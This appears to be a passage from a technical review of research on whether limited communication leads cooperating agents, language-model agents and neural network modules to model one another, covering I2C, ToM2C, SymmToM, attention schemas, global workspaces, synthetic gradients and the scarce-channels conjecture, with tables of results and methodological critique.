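The random team asked about as often as the I2C team, so the difference between them comes from whom the agents asked. The added loss made a difference of 0.04, which is small next to standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.20. Early in an episode, when they were still choosing landmarks, I2C agents contacted more than 80% of the teammates they could see, and this fell to about 10% by the end.

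Agents that asked every teammate did worse than agents that asked only a few. Messages that carry no penalty can't hurt an optimal team, so the result reflects how hard it is to learn from many messages. A cap on messages can therefore help a team just by making learning easier.

Ding and colleagues also used I2C to reduce the number of messages in TarMAC, a method in which every agent broadcasts, and tested the combination on Traffic Junction. On the medium junction, cars sent about 34% fewer messages than with plain TarMAC and succeeded in 97.9% of runs, compared with 97.6%. On the hard junction, they sent about 37% fewer and succeeded in 92.2%, compared with 89.2%. Without messages, cars succeeded in only 79.2% of runs on the medium junction and 48.1% on the hard one. In this version, however, the critic measured the influence of the messages themselves, and the cars needed no information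 about any particular teammate to decide when to ask.

### Inferring goals before sending a message

ToM2C gives agents a more complete partner model. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested it in *TOM2C* with four rotating sensors whose task is to keep five moving targets in view. Each sensor has the positions and directions of the others but detects only the targets in its own range. A built-in "theory of mind" network estimates which targets each teammate can detect and which it will follow. The network is trained on the targets that teammates actually detect and follow.

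The estimates of what teammates could see were right 98.1% of the time, and the estimates of which targets they would follow were right 80.2% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time for both. What a teammate can see depends mostly on geometry, as it did for the chimpanzee-inspired agents, while its choice of targets is closer to a hidden goal.

A sensor uses these estimates to avoid targets that a teammate will probably cover and to decide whom to contact. Unusually, its message describes the receiver, reporting which targets the sender expects the receiver to follow. After the initial training, the researchers compare each receiver's plan with and without the messages it receives, then train the sender to stop contacting agents whose plans barely change.

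| Method | Targets covered | Links used | Numbers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToM2C | 75.4% | 6.0 | 30 |
| TarMAC | 70.6% | 12.0 | 384 |
| MAPPO (no messages) | 66.9% | 0 | 0 |
| I2C | 66.3% | 7.2 | 259 |
| HiT-MAC (central coordinator) | 61.5% | 8.0 | 164 |

Most of the saving comes from shorter messages. A ToM2C message contains five numbers, one per target, while an I2C message contains 36. ToM2C used 16% fewer links than I2C but sent 88% fewer numbers. The pruning step reduced the number of links from 9.4 to 6.0.

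Wang and colleagues also tried the task with seven landmarks. ToM2C used more links than I2C (22.5 compared with 14.2) but sent far fewer numbers (67 compared with 511). Its reward was −0.79, well above I2C's −1.59 and slightly below HiT-MAC's −0.61. But ToM2C and HiT-MAC had a ready-made controller that steered agents to their chosen landmarks, while the other methods had to learn to steer, so the partner model may have had little to do with ToM2C's lead over I2C. I2C scored −0.73 in its own designers' version of the task, which had shorter episodes, so rankings like this one depend heavily on the set-up.

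On the sensor task, Wang and colleagues ran the four-way comparison needed for $V$. They tested the full agent and versions without the theory-of-mind network, the messages, or both. Removing both leaves A2C, a basic learning algorithm.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| With the theory-of-mind network | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Without it | 67.7% | 38.4% |

On these figures, the partner model adds 7.7 percentage points of coverage when the sensors can communicate and 33.2 when they can't, which is the pattern we would expect if limits on communication lead agents to model one another.

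However, the second figure depends almost entirely on how badly A2C did. MAPPO, a stronger learning algorithm, covered 66.9% of the targets with no messages and no partner model. If we put MAPPO in the last cell, the partner model adds only 4.7 points without messages, less than it adds with them. This comparison is flawed too, because ToM2C itself trains with A2C and might also have improved with a better algorithm. In the cell with messages but no network, removing the network also changes what the sensors can send, because ToM2C's messages consist of the network's estimates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that removing it also breaks their scheme for choosing whom to contact. The experiment therefore can't establish whether losing the channel raises or lowers the value of a partner model.

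### Keeping a record of what others have heard

Agents may also need to track what their partners know, as the optimal sender does. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) built a game, SymmToM, around this need. Three or four agents move on a grid, and each starts with a few pieces of information. On each turn, an agent can move one square and speak one piece that it knows. Agents see the whole grid but hear only agents on neighbouring squares, so an agent may see two others meet without knowing what they said. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its base, where it earns a large reward and forgets what it has learned from others. Each agent has its own reward, so the game isn't a Dec-POMDP, although the agents gain by sharing information.

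Sclar and colleagues gave some agents a table of who knows what. An agent marks a piece of information as known to a teammate if the teammate started with it, which is public, if the agent spoke it within the teammate's hearing, or if the agent heard someone else speak it near the teammate. Three versions of the agent handle conversations it can see but not hear differently. The conservative version assumes the speakers shared nothing. The greedy version assumes each speaker chose the piece that the fewest agents nearby knew. The third learns to estimate the probability that a speaker chose each piece.

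The researchers trained nine runs of each kind of agent in 12 settings. The table gives the average reward per agent in three of them.

| Agent | 3 agents, small grid, 6 pieces | 4 agents, small grid, 4 pieces | 3 agents, large grid, 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 18 | 34 | 33 |
| Ordinary recurrent memory | 19 | 30 | 24 |
| Conservative table | 26 | 40 | 55 |
| Greedy table | 26 | 34 | 61 |
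| Learned estimates | 20 | 36 | 24 |
| True knowledge of all agents | 48 | 70 | 40 |

The best of the three versions averaged 42% more reward than ordinary recurrent memory. But in 11 of the 12 settings, no other agent matched those given correct information about what everyone knew. The exception was the setting in the last column, where results varied widely between runs.

The successful versions followed fixed rules, so the experiment shows that correct records are useful. The one attempt to learn part of those records seldom helped. The table also includes what the agent itself knows, which an agent without memory would forget and a recurrent one would have to learn to store. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the agent's better record of its own knowledge. Testing an agent with only its own column of the table would show how much the other columns add.

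Even agents with true information about what the others knew did not always play well. A simple scripted strategy beat them when there were more pieces than agents. In one test on the small grid, an agent had to work out what two distant agents had probably told each other and then move towards the right partner. Agents with the true information never succeeded and went to the wrong partner in 79% of trials, while agents with the greedy table succeeded in 25%.

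Sclar and colleagues kept the hearing range in SymmToM at one square throughout. Extending it step by step would test how the limit on communication affects the value of modelling other agents. If the range covered the whole grid, agents would hear every conversation, and the rules for guessing at unheard ones would be useless.

### Rewards for improving a partner's beliefs

ToM2C and TACO train agents to make accurate predictions, which changes what their networks represent without directly rewarding any action. A reward for accurate beliefs also changes what the agents are trying to achieve. Fuchs and colleagues' Hanabi players and Tian and colleagues' Guide and Listener had belief estimates built in, but they benefited only once they were also rewarded for accurate beliefs.

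These results suggest that agents can fail to use a partner model when they don't learn how to act on it from the task reward alone. But such a bonus also makes the model's value harder to measure, because a team trained with it may do better by learning to be more informative, even if its members don't understand each other any better. Comparing that team with one that has the bonus during training but no belief estimates as an input would separate the two effects.

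### Networks that predict their own attention

An agent might also develop a model of its partner from a model of itself. According to attention schema theory, which comes from neuroscience, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses the same mechanisms to model other people's. In an artificial network, attention gives some parts of the input more weight than others, and an attention schema is an added part that learns to predict those weights or their effect.

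Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, tried this with cooperating agents. A recurrent module, the attention schema, learned to predict the output of an agent's attention and switched off some attention weights. They compared this design with four other ways of connecting attention to a recurrent module. In one game, agents earned more when the team could see fewer ghosts, and in another, two agents cleaned a maze together. The attention schema did best in both, but Liu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and the advantage as "marginal". They measured only reward, and an agent may avoid ghosts better because it controls its own attention better, without predicting other agents.

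Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) later tested the link to other agents directly in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They first trained networks to sort images into two classes. They recorded the attention of some of these networks, the senders, and scrambled half of the records. Other networks, the receivers, then learned to tell real records from scrambled ones, with only their final layers still trainable. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

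| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Networks with a schema judged attention more accurately, and their own attention was much easier to judge. Farrell and colleagues report a partial eta squared (the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors' effects are set aside) of 0.57 for the sender's schema, 0.09 for the receiver's and 0.05 for the interaction between them. Greater complexity in general is unlikely to explain these effects, because schemas made no significant difference to how well networks classified images or learned a second image task after the first.

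The large sender effect may have another cause. The schema module also sets some attention weights to zero, and scrambling may be easier to spot in the sparser patterns that result. A control network that could set weights to zero but never learned to predict its own attention would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Farrell and colleagues then had pairs of networks colour in an image. On each turn, both chose pixels without knowing the other's current choice, and they shared the reward

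$$R = \frac{0.5\,n_{\text{new}}}{1 + 1.7\,n_{\text{overlap}}},$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of newly painted pixels and $n_{\text{overlap}}$ the number that both chose. Averaged over training, pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04, mixed pairs earned 1.91 and pairs without a schema earned 1.76. Overlap fell by less, from 57.8 pixels without schemas to 54.5 with two.

In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema came to paint few pixels, while its partner painted more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made the first network easier to predict. But a network that paints little is also easy to avoid, so the pair may just have divided the work unequally. The game also doesn't require prediction, since the networks would never overlap if one always painted the left half of the image and the other the right half.

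Neither study varied how much the agents could communicate, so neither shows the effect of limiting communication. But they raise the possibility that agents that can't communicate become easier to predict instead of better at predicting one another, and a simple model is enough to predict such a partner.

### Language models that answer better than they act

Agents built on language models are pretrained on human writing, much of it about what people know and want. If such an agent models its partner, it may have learned to do so during pretraining. Restricting its messages therefore tests whether it uses this ability, not whether restrictions create it.

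*EnactToM*, the May 2026 benchmark that restricts agents' rooms and messages, measures both what agents do in 300 household tasks and what they can report. The team succeeds if the objects end up where they should. At the end of each attempt, the researchers also ask the agents what their teammates know, such as what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in.

The benchmark has a standard set of tasks and a hard set. The table shows the average success rates of the four models whose runs were all complete.

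| Model | Standard: task | Standard: questions | Hard: task | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| O3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard set, none of the seven models tested completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered the questions correctly 45.0% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that models can report their partners' knowledge but can't reliably use it. (The benchmark is meant to grow as models improve, and newer models may well do better.)

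The standard set doesn't show the same gap, and both Gemini models completed tasks there more often than they answered the questions. How the researchers made the hard set may explain part of the difference. An AI system wrote new tasks using existing ones as examples, and for the hard set, more of those examples were tasks that models had failed to complete. This selects for difficulty in carrying out the tasks rather than in answering the questions. The sample may also be smaller than reported, because the percentages fit 40 tasks in each set, not the 150 that the paper states.

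The timing of the questions also matters, because an agent may learn what its partner knows only after the partner has acted on a wrong guess. The agent can then answer correctly at the end even though it lacked the information when it needed it. Asking the same question just before the decisive action would show whether the agent formed the belief too late or had it in time and failed to use it.

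Still, lack of physical skill can't easily explain the failures. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that agents could complete it when every agent knew everything. In a sample of 40 failures, they attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. In seven, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after its partner had acted without it. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. One agent, the only one that knew which table to use, first tried to contact a teammate it couldn't reach and then sent an irrelevant fact to the one it could reach.

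The researchers also relaxed the rule against explaining how to coordinate in an agent's private instructions, and the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Evidently, many of the agents could follow a plan for sharing information but had failed to work one out by reasoning about what their partners knew.

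## Experiments on modules inside one neural network

The parts of a single neural network also have to work together. A module is a part with dense internal connections and few connections to the rest of the network. If two modules can exchange little information, each might develop a model of the other, just as agents might.

Narrow links between modules could have three effects:

- The modules specialise, so that each does a different part of the task.
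- They adopt a common code, so that any module can use any other's messages.
- They predict each other, so that one module holds information about another's state that no message delivered.

Only prediction would give a module a partner model. Most experiments on modules measure specialisation, or just how well the whole network performs.

### How modules differ from agents

The modules of a network usually train on one loss, a number that measures the network's error. Backpropagation works back from this loss through every connection, so if module A passes a number to module B, training adjusts A according to how a slightly different number would have changed the loss. Two modules can therefore become well matched during training even if they exchange very little afterwards. An agent that learns only from its team's reward gets much cruder feedback about its messages.

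The difference is one of degree, because some agents also learn what to send from gradients sent back from the receiver, as in DIAL. *Coordinating Policies Among Multiple Agents via an Intelligent Communication Channel* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the usual approach in recent work on communicating agents.

Unlike B in the corridor game, modules also can't watch their partners move. A module receives only its own input and what arrives through its links, so if the modules' inputs are unrelated, closing the links leaves each module with no evidence about its partners.

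### Two modules and two digits

Béna and Goodman (2024), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, built a small network to test whether sparse links make modules specialise. In the main version, each of two recurrent modules sees an image of one handwritten digit. The network must report one of the digits, and which one depends on whether both are odd or both even. (It must also report the remaining digit as a second answer, which keeps the two equally important.)

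Suppose one module receives a 0 and the other a 3. Neither digit alone determines which the network should report first. To determine the order, each module needs only one bit from the other: whether the other's digit is odd or even. The modules can therefore divide the work cleanly with very little communication.

Each of the two modules has 25 neurons, all connected to one another. A fraction $p$ of the 625 possible links between the modules exists in each direction. Béna and Goodman varied $p$ from 1/625 (a single link) to 1 (all 625). The network runs for two to five steps, and its output is then the more confident of the two modules' answers.

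They measured how closely each module was tied to each digit in three ways.

1. Probing: they froze the network and trained a separate one to read a digit from one module's activity.
2. Ablation: they trained a readout on both modules together, then silenced one module and checked how much worse the readout became at each digit.
3. Correlation: they held one digit fixed, varied the other and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

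They rescaled each score so that 0 means no link between module and digit and 1 means a perfect one. If $\bar M_{mk}$ is the score for module $m$ and digit $k$, the network's specialisation is

$$\mathcal F = \tfrac12\left|(\bar M_{11}-\bar M_{12})-(\bar M_{21}-\bar M_{22})\right|.$$

It is 1 if each module is tied only to its own digit and 0 if both modules are tied to the digits in the same way.

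The ideal one-bit solution would score slightly below 1 on the probing measure. Each module would identify its own digit perfectly and receive only whether the other was odd or even. A probe could then identify the other digit with 20% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. That accuracy rescales to $(0.2-0.1)/0.9 = 0.11$, so $\mathcal F$ would be 0.89.

### How narrow the links had to be

Network scientists use a measure called $Q$ to describe how strongly a network's connections divide it into modules. For this network,

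$$Q = \frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

| Links in each direction | Share of possible links | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.36 |
| 69 | 11% | 0.40 |
| 12 | 1.9% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation even when $Q$ was above 0.4, a level that researchers usually consider very modular. All three measures of specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum of 0.5, when almost all the links between the modules had gone. Béna and Goodman don't give a cut-off, but networks with one to 12 of these links all have a $Q$ within 0.02 of the maximum.

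Even a single link can carry more than one bit, because it transmits a neuron's activity, which is a number, at several steps. In principle, it could carry enough information to distinguish all ten digits.

Specialisation was also stronger when the modules had fewer neurons, when they shared an output layer, and when they saw letters from two different sets instead of digits from the same set. It was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same. When both modules saw both digits, specialisation depended mainly on module size, and the modules divided the work only when one module was too small to recognise both digits.

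When each module had its own output, one often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. This is also a division of labour, but it lowers $\mathcal F$ because the deciding module needs information about both digits.

### Fewer links, less information about the partner

Unlike the researchers who varied message budgets, Béna and Goodman also probed for a partner's private information. Their probe measures how much the first module holds about the second digit, which only its partner receives. High specialisation means that it holds little. With fewer links, the modules held less about each other's digits, which goes against the claim that limits on communication cause agents to model one another.

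They also tracked specialisation from step to step in networks with a shared output layer. With many links, specialisation fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. It kept falling if the images were noisy, so that each step brought new information. In another test, each digit emerged from noise at a random moment. When only one digit had appeared, the module still receiving only noise came to represent the other module's digit. This happened faster in networks with more links.

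The data-processing inequality predicts this pattern. The digits in the main experiment were independent and each module received only one, so any information it had about the other digit came through the links. This corresponds to the corridor game in which both agents choose at once and silence gives B no evidence about A. The version with shared inputs has the opposite problem, because each module can see both digits clearly and has nothing to infer.

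A fairer test would give each module a clear image of its own digit and a blurred image of its partner's. A module with many links to its partner could ignore the blurred image and wait for a message, but one with no links, or a single noisy link, would benefit from learning to identify the blurred digit. Researchers could probe each module for its partner's digit just before the first exchange. If scarce links lead modules to infer what their partners know, the probe should be more accurate in networks with fewer links.

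Such a test would also have to account for the training signal. When one of Béna and Goodman's modules makes the decision, gradients reach the other module only through the links between them. Removing links therefore restricts both messages and training feedback, and either restriction could change what the modules learn.

### A small common store

A designer can give modules one shared place to leave information instead of linking them directly. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that specialised parts of the mind communicate through a small shared store whose contents reach every part. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) added such a store to transformers and modular recurrent networks in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*.

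1. Each module processes its own input.
2. The modules compete to write to a few memory slots. An attention mechanism compares each module's state with what the slots already contain. In the stricter version, only a fixed number of the highest-scoring modules may write.
3. Every module reads the updated slots and adjusts its own state.

In one experiment, the network watched bouncing balls and predicted where they would go. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how cleanly the network separated the balls. The index is 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for chance.

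| Communication between modules | Separation of balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, between pairs | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| Workspace with 2 slots | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.35 | 0.080 |

The paper cites the drop at ten slots as support for limiting bandwidth. But going from five slots to eight changed almost nothing, while adding two more undid most of the gain. An effect of bandwidth would more likely be gradual, and training may have gone wrong with ten slots. The improvement was also small in a task that required following an object through a video while other objects sometimes covered it. The best workspace model was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a transformer with ordinary attention, and the spread between runs was about as large as the difference.

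Goyal and colleagues argue that modules trained to use one workspace should develop a shared language. However, their main experiments measure performance and the division of labour, but not whether different modules' messages mean the same thing. The design also partly imposes a common code, because the same weights transform every module's state as it enters the workspace.

A workspace may even make partner models less necessary. In the theoretical problems, the optimal sender had to track what information the receiver already had. In a workspace, the slots record what every module has been able to read, and that record affects what the modules write next. The attention mechanism also compares the states of all the modules, so no module has to estimate whether another has more important information.

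### Messages from a shared codebook

In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues restricted the content of messages between modules rather than where modules send them. Their method cuts each message into $G$ segments and replaces each segment with the closest of $L$ entries in a codebook that all the modules share. A message can then take at most $L^G$ values. With 15 segments and 30 entries, that is at most about 74 bits.

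The researchers tried this on transformers, treating each position in the input as a module. The transformers answered questions about coloured shapes, and some questions required comparing two or three objects.

| Messages | Three objects | Two objects | One object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 57.3% | 76.0% | 97.8% |
| 1 segment | 58.5% | 80.5% | 98.5% |
| 8 segments | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.8% |
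| 16 segments | 61.3% | 84.0% | 98.0% |

They also used the method in networks that predicted movement in eight Atari games. The paper reports significant improvements in six of them, but its p-values are below 0.05 in only five.

Easier learning could explain these gains. Liu, Lamb and colleagues prove a bound on how far a network's behaviour on new data can differ from its behaviour in training, and the bound shrinks as the number of possible messages falls. Similarly, I2C agents did better when they consulted fewer teammates. The benefit seems to come mainly from restricting communication, since making other parts of the network discrete helped much less on a task that involved adding numbers.

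The modules here share a code by design, because they must all use the same codebook. Two modules could still use the same entry to mean different things. The researchers suggest that shared symbols should make it easier to swap one component for another, which would resemble pairing agents from separate training runs. However, their tests kept the trained modules together and changed the number of objects or the size of the images.

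### Modules that communicate in phase

Some neuroscientists think that groups of neurons exchange information best when their rhythms line up. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, built a network called SyncNet on this principle. Each module has a content state and a separate phase, which is a vector of length one. With $M$ modules that see parts of the image, plus one that gives the answer, module $k$ receives

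$$r_k = \frac1M\sum_{j\neq k} m_j\,\langle z_j, z_k\rangle,$$

where $m_j$ is the message from module $j$ and $\langle z_j, z_k\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between the two phases. A message arrives at full strength if the phases point the same way, at half strength if they are 60 degrees apart and not at all if they are at right angles. The module that gives the answer receives the question but never sees the image, so it depends on the other modules' messages.

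Willems and colleagues tested whether the network could handle new combinations of familiar objects. Each question asked whether two objects in a picture stood in a particular relation, such as one being above the other. In the hardest version, each object on the left of a question appeared with only one partner during training. SyncNet answered 72.9% of questions about new pairs correctly, 5.1 percentage points more than the next best model. Guessing would give 50%. On the questions about coloured shapes, SyncNet scored 91.9% overall, below the workspace model's 94.7%.

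An ordinary transformer in their comparison answered 98.3% of the two-object questions correctly. In the codebook experiment, Liu, Lamb and colleagues' transformer answered 76% correctly with continuous messages and 88% with discrete ones. The two groups trained their networks differently, but discrete messages evidently can't help a better-trained transformer nearly as much.

The researchers then interfered with the trained network. These are the effects on the hardest version of the object-pair task.

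| Change | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Stop the phases from changing | −22.8 |
| Give all the modules the same phase | −24.2 |
| Shuffle the phases among the modules | −1.9 |
| Shuffle phases and content together | −23.2 |

Shuffling phases and content together moves each part of the image to a different module but keeps each phase with its content. Accuracy fell to chance, so the modules can't have been interchangeable. This is good evidence that they specialise, although it doesn't show what each module does.

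Synchrony was unnecessary. Newly trained networks that matched senders with receivers by content instead of phase reached 70.2% or 72.5% accuracy, depending on the version. Both results are within the noise of SyncNet's 72.9%.

SyncNet also puts little pressure on its modules to predict each other, because the small network that controls how strongly two modules communicate already has access to the content of both. It uses that content to adjust the modules' phases, which set the strength of communication.

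### Modules trained to predict one another

None of these experiments tests whether modules come to predict each other without being trained to. Synthetic gradients train a predictor deliberately. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, wanted to spare modules a long wait during training. Normally, a module can't update its weights until the rest of the network has finished its computation and the error signal has travelled back. With synthetic gradients:

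1. Module A sends its output $h_A$ to module B.
2. A small predictor attached to B immediately estimates the error signal that A would eventually receive, $\hat\delta_A = M_B(h_A)$.
3. A updates its weights using this estimate.
4. When the true signal $\delta_A$ becomes available, the predictor learns from the difference by reducing $\lVert\hat\delta_A-\delta_A\rVert^2$.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested synthetic gradients on two recurrent networks. Network A received a stream of digits and, every four steps, reported how many had been odd. Network B ran only every four steps, received a message from A and reported how many 3s had appeared in the last 16 steps. A's own task depends only on whether each digit is odd, so it doesn't require A to distinguish a 3 from a 7. When no feedback passed from B to A, B did badly. With synthetic gradients, A learned to send the information B's task required.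 B became about as accurate as when the two networks trained together by ordinary backpropagation, and A reached its final performance in less than half as many training steps because it could update four times as often.

The predictor has to capture how B will respond to a message, which is information about B's policy. But it is used only to guide training, and the finished network produces its answers without it. In its simplest form, the predictor also takes only the message as input, so it can't reflect changes in B's current state. It is therefore not a partner model in the sense used here.

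Another of Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments comes closer to one module modelling another. They gave each layer of a network a second predictor, which estimated from the original image what the previous layer would have sent, so that a layer could keep working while the previous one was busy. The network learned only slightly more slowly and still classified handwritten digits with an error of about 2%. Each layer therefore used a prediction of another layer's activity when the real message was unavailable. But the designers had built the predictor in and trained it on the previous layer's actual output, much as TACO's agents learned to reconstruct their teammates' messages.

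Changing the feedback also changes what modules represent. In *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017) proved that training with synthetic gradients converges for linear networks, but found that it can lead to drastically different representations in individual layers. An experiment that narrows the links between modules should therefore control the feedback separately.

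### A penalty for relying on messages

Liu, Shah and colleagues brought the workspace back to teams of agents, with an addition that bears directly on the causal claim. Agents write to a shared store, read from it and use what they read to select one of several policies. They maximise

$$\mathbb E[r]-\beta\, I(Z;M\mid S),$$

where $r$ is the team's reward, $Z$ is the agent's choice of policy, $M$ is the message it reads and $S$ is what it already knows. The penalty is proportional to how much the message changes the agent's choice.

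An agent can avoid this penalty by ignoring the message or by predicting it. Suppose that in the corridor game A sends B a message naming the corridor A will take, and B always takes the other. If B has no other clue, the message determines its choice and B incurs a penalty of $\beta$ times one bit. If B has already worked out A's corridor by watching A cross the hall, the message doesn't change B's choice. B then incurs no penalty, and the team still earns its full 1.5 points.

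In theory, then, penalizing agents for relying on messages rewards inference even when the messages are complete. Liu, Shah and colleagues introduced this penalty to make agents more independent, and report that their method outperforms existing ones on several cooperative tasks. Agents could have earned the higher rewards either by learning to anticipate messages or by learning to do without them. Training teams with several values of $\beta$ and probing $S$ for a message's content before the message arrives would help distinguish the two.

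### The scarce-channels conjecture

In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (johnswentworth, 2023), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a more general account of what passes between distant parts of a network. He contrasts twelve people in a tiny house, where communication is abundant and privacy is scarce, with a few hundred fur trappers scattered across Montana, who have plenty of privacy but little communication. Wentworth suggests that brains and neural networks start out like the trappers, with almost no information passing between their parts.

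If so, training has to build each internal channel piece by piece, and a longer channel takes more work. It should build one only where the task requires it, and make it as small as possible. Now consider a network that generates photographs. Two opposite corners of a photograph have little in common except facts about the whole scene, such as whether it was taken at night. Only such facts would help the network to make the corners consistent, so only they would justify a long internal channel. Wentworth concludes that the information a network carries over long distances inside itself should match the information that its environment carries over long distances. (The match runs one way, because a network may lack some of the environment's abstractions altogether.)

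He calls this an "intuitive story" and points out a loophole. Two channels may depend on the same parameters, in which case training that strengthens the useful channel also strengthens the other, even though it wasn't selected for.

Erik Jenner objected to the starting assumption in a comment on the post. His example was a network with random weights, layers of equal width and an invertible activation function. A random square matrix is invertible with probability one, so an observer who knows the weights can recover the input exactly from the output, and the mutual information between input and output is maximal. Jenner suggested that a random network preserves information but leaves it in a form that is hard to use, and that the argument needs a different measure of information.

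Wentworth replied that this was "probably basically correct" for neural networks viewed in the simplest way. He thought mutual information might still work if the weights were treated as unknown, although the calculation might not be practical. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input, which is 1 or −1, by a single weight that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. An observer who knows the weight can recover the input from the output, gaining one bit, but one who doesn't know it learns nothing, because either output is equally likely whatever the input was. An untrained module is arguably like the observer who doesn't know the weight, since it hasn't yet adapted to the module that sends to it.

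Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, doubted that distance means much inside common networks. He argued that changing just two parameters in a transformer can bring any two inputs together. If he is right, connecting distant inputs may take little training, and there would be less reason to expect that only the environment's abstractions are carried between distant parts of a network.

The conjecture is about abstractions of the environment, not models of other modules. It predicts what information will pass between two parts of a network, but not what one part will infer about the other when little information passes between them.

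Béna and Goodman's experiment bears on the prediction that channels will be as small as possible. Their modules needed to exchange only one bit each, but when the modules had many links between them, specialisation fell far below the 0.89 that a one-bit exchange would give. Each module must have received much more information about its partner's digit than whether it was odd or even. Wentworth could reply that densely linked modules don't start with scarce channels, or that the loophole applies here, since links that can convey whether a digit is odd can easily convey which digit it is.
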